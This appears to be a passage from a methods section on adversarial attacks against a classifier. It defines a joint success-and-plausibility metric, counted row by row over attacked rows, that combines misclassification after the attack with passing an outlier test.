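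- **The joint rate of success and plausibility.** This is the share of all attacked rows that the model classified correctly before the attack, misclassifies afterwards, and that pass the outlier test. Counting it row by row avoids multiplying two averages that may cover different rows.
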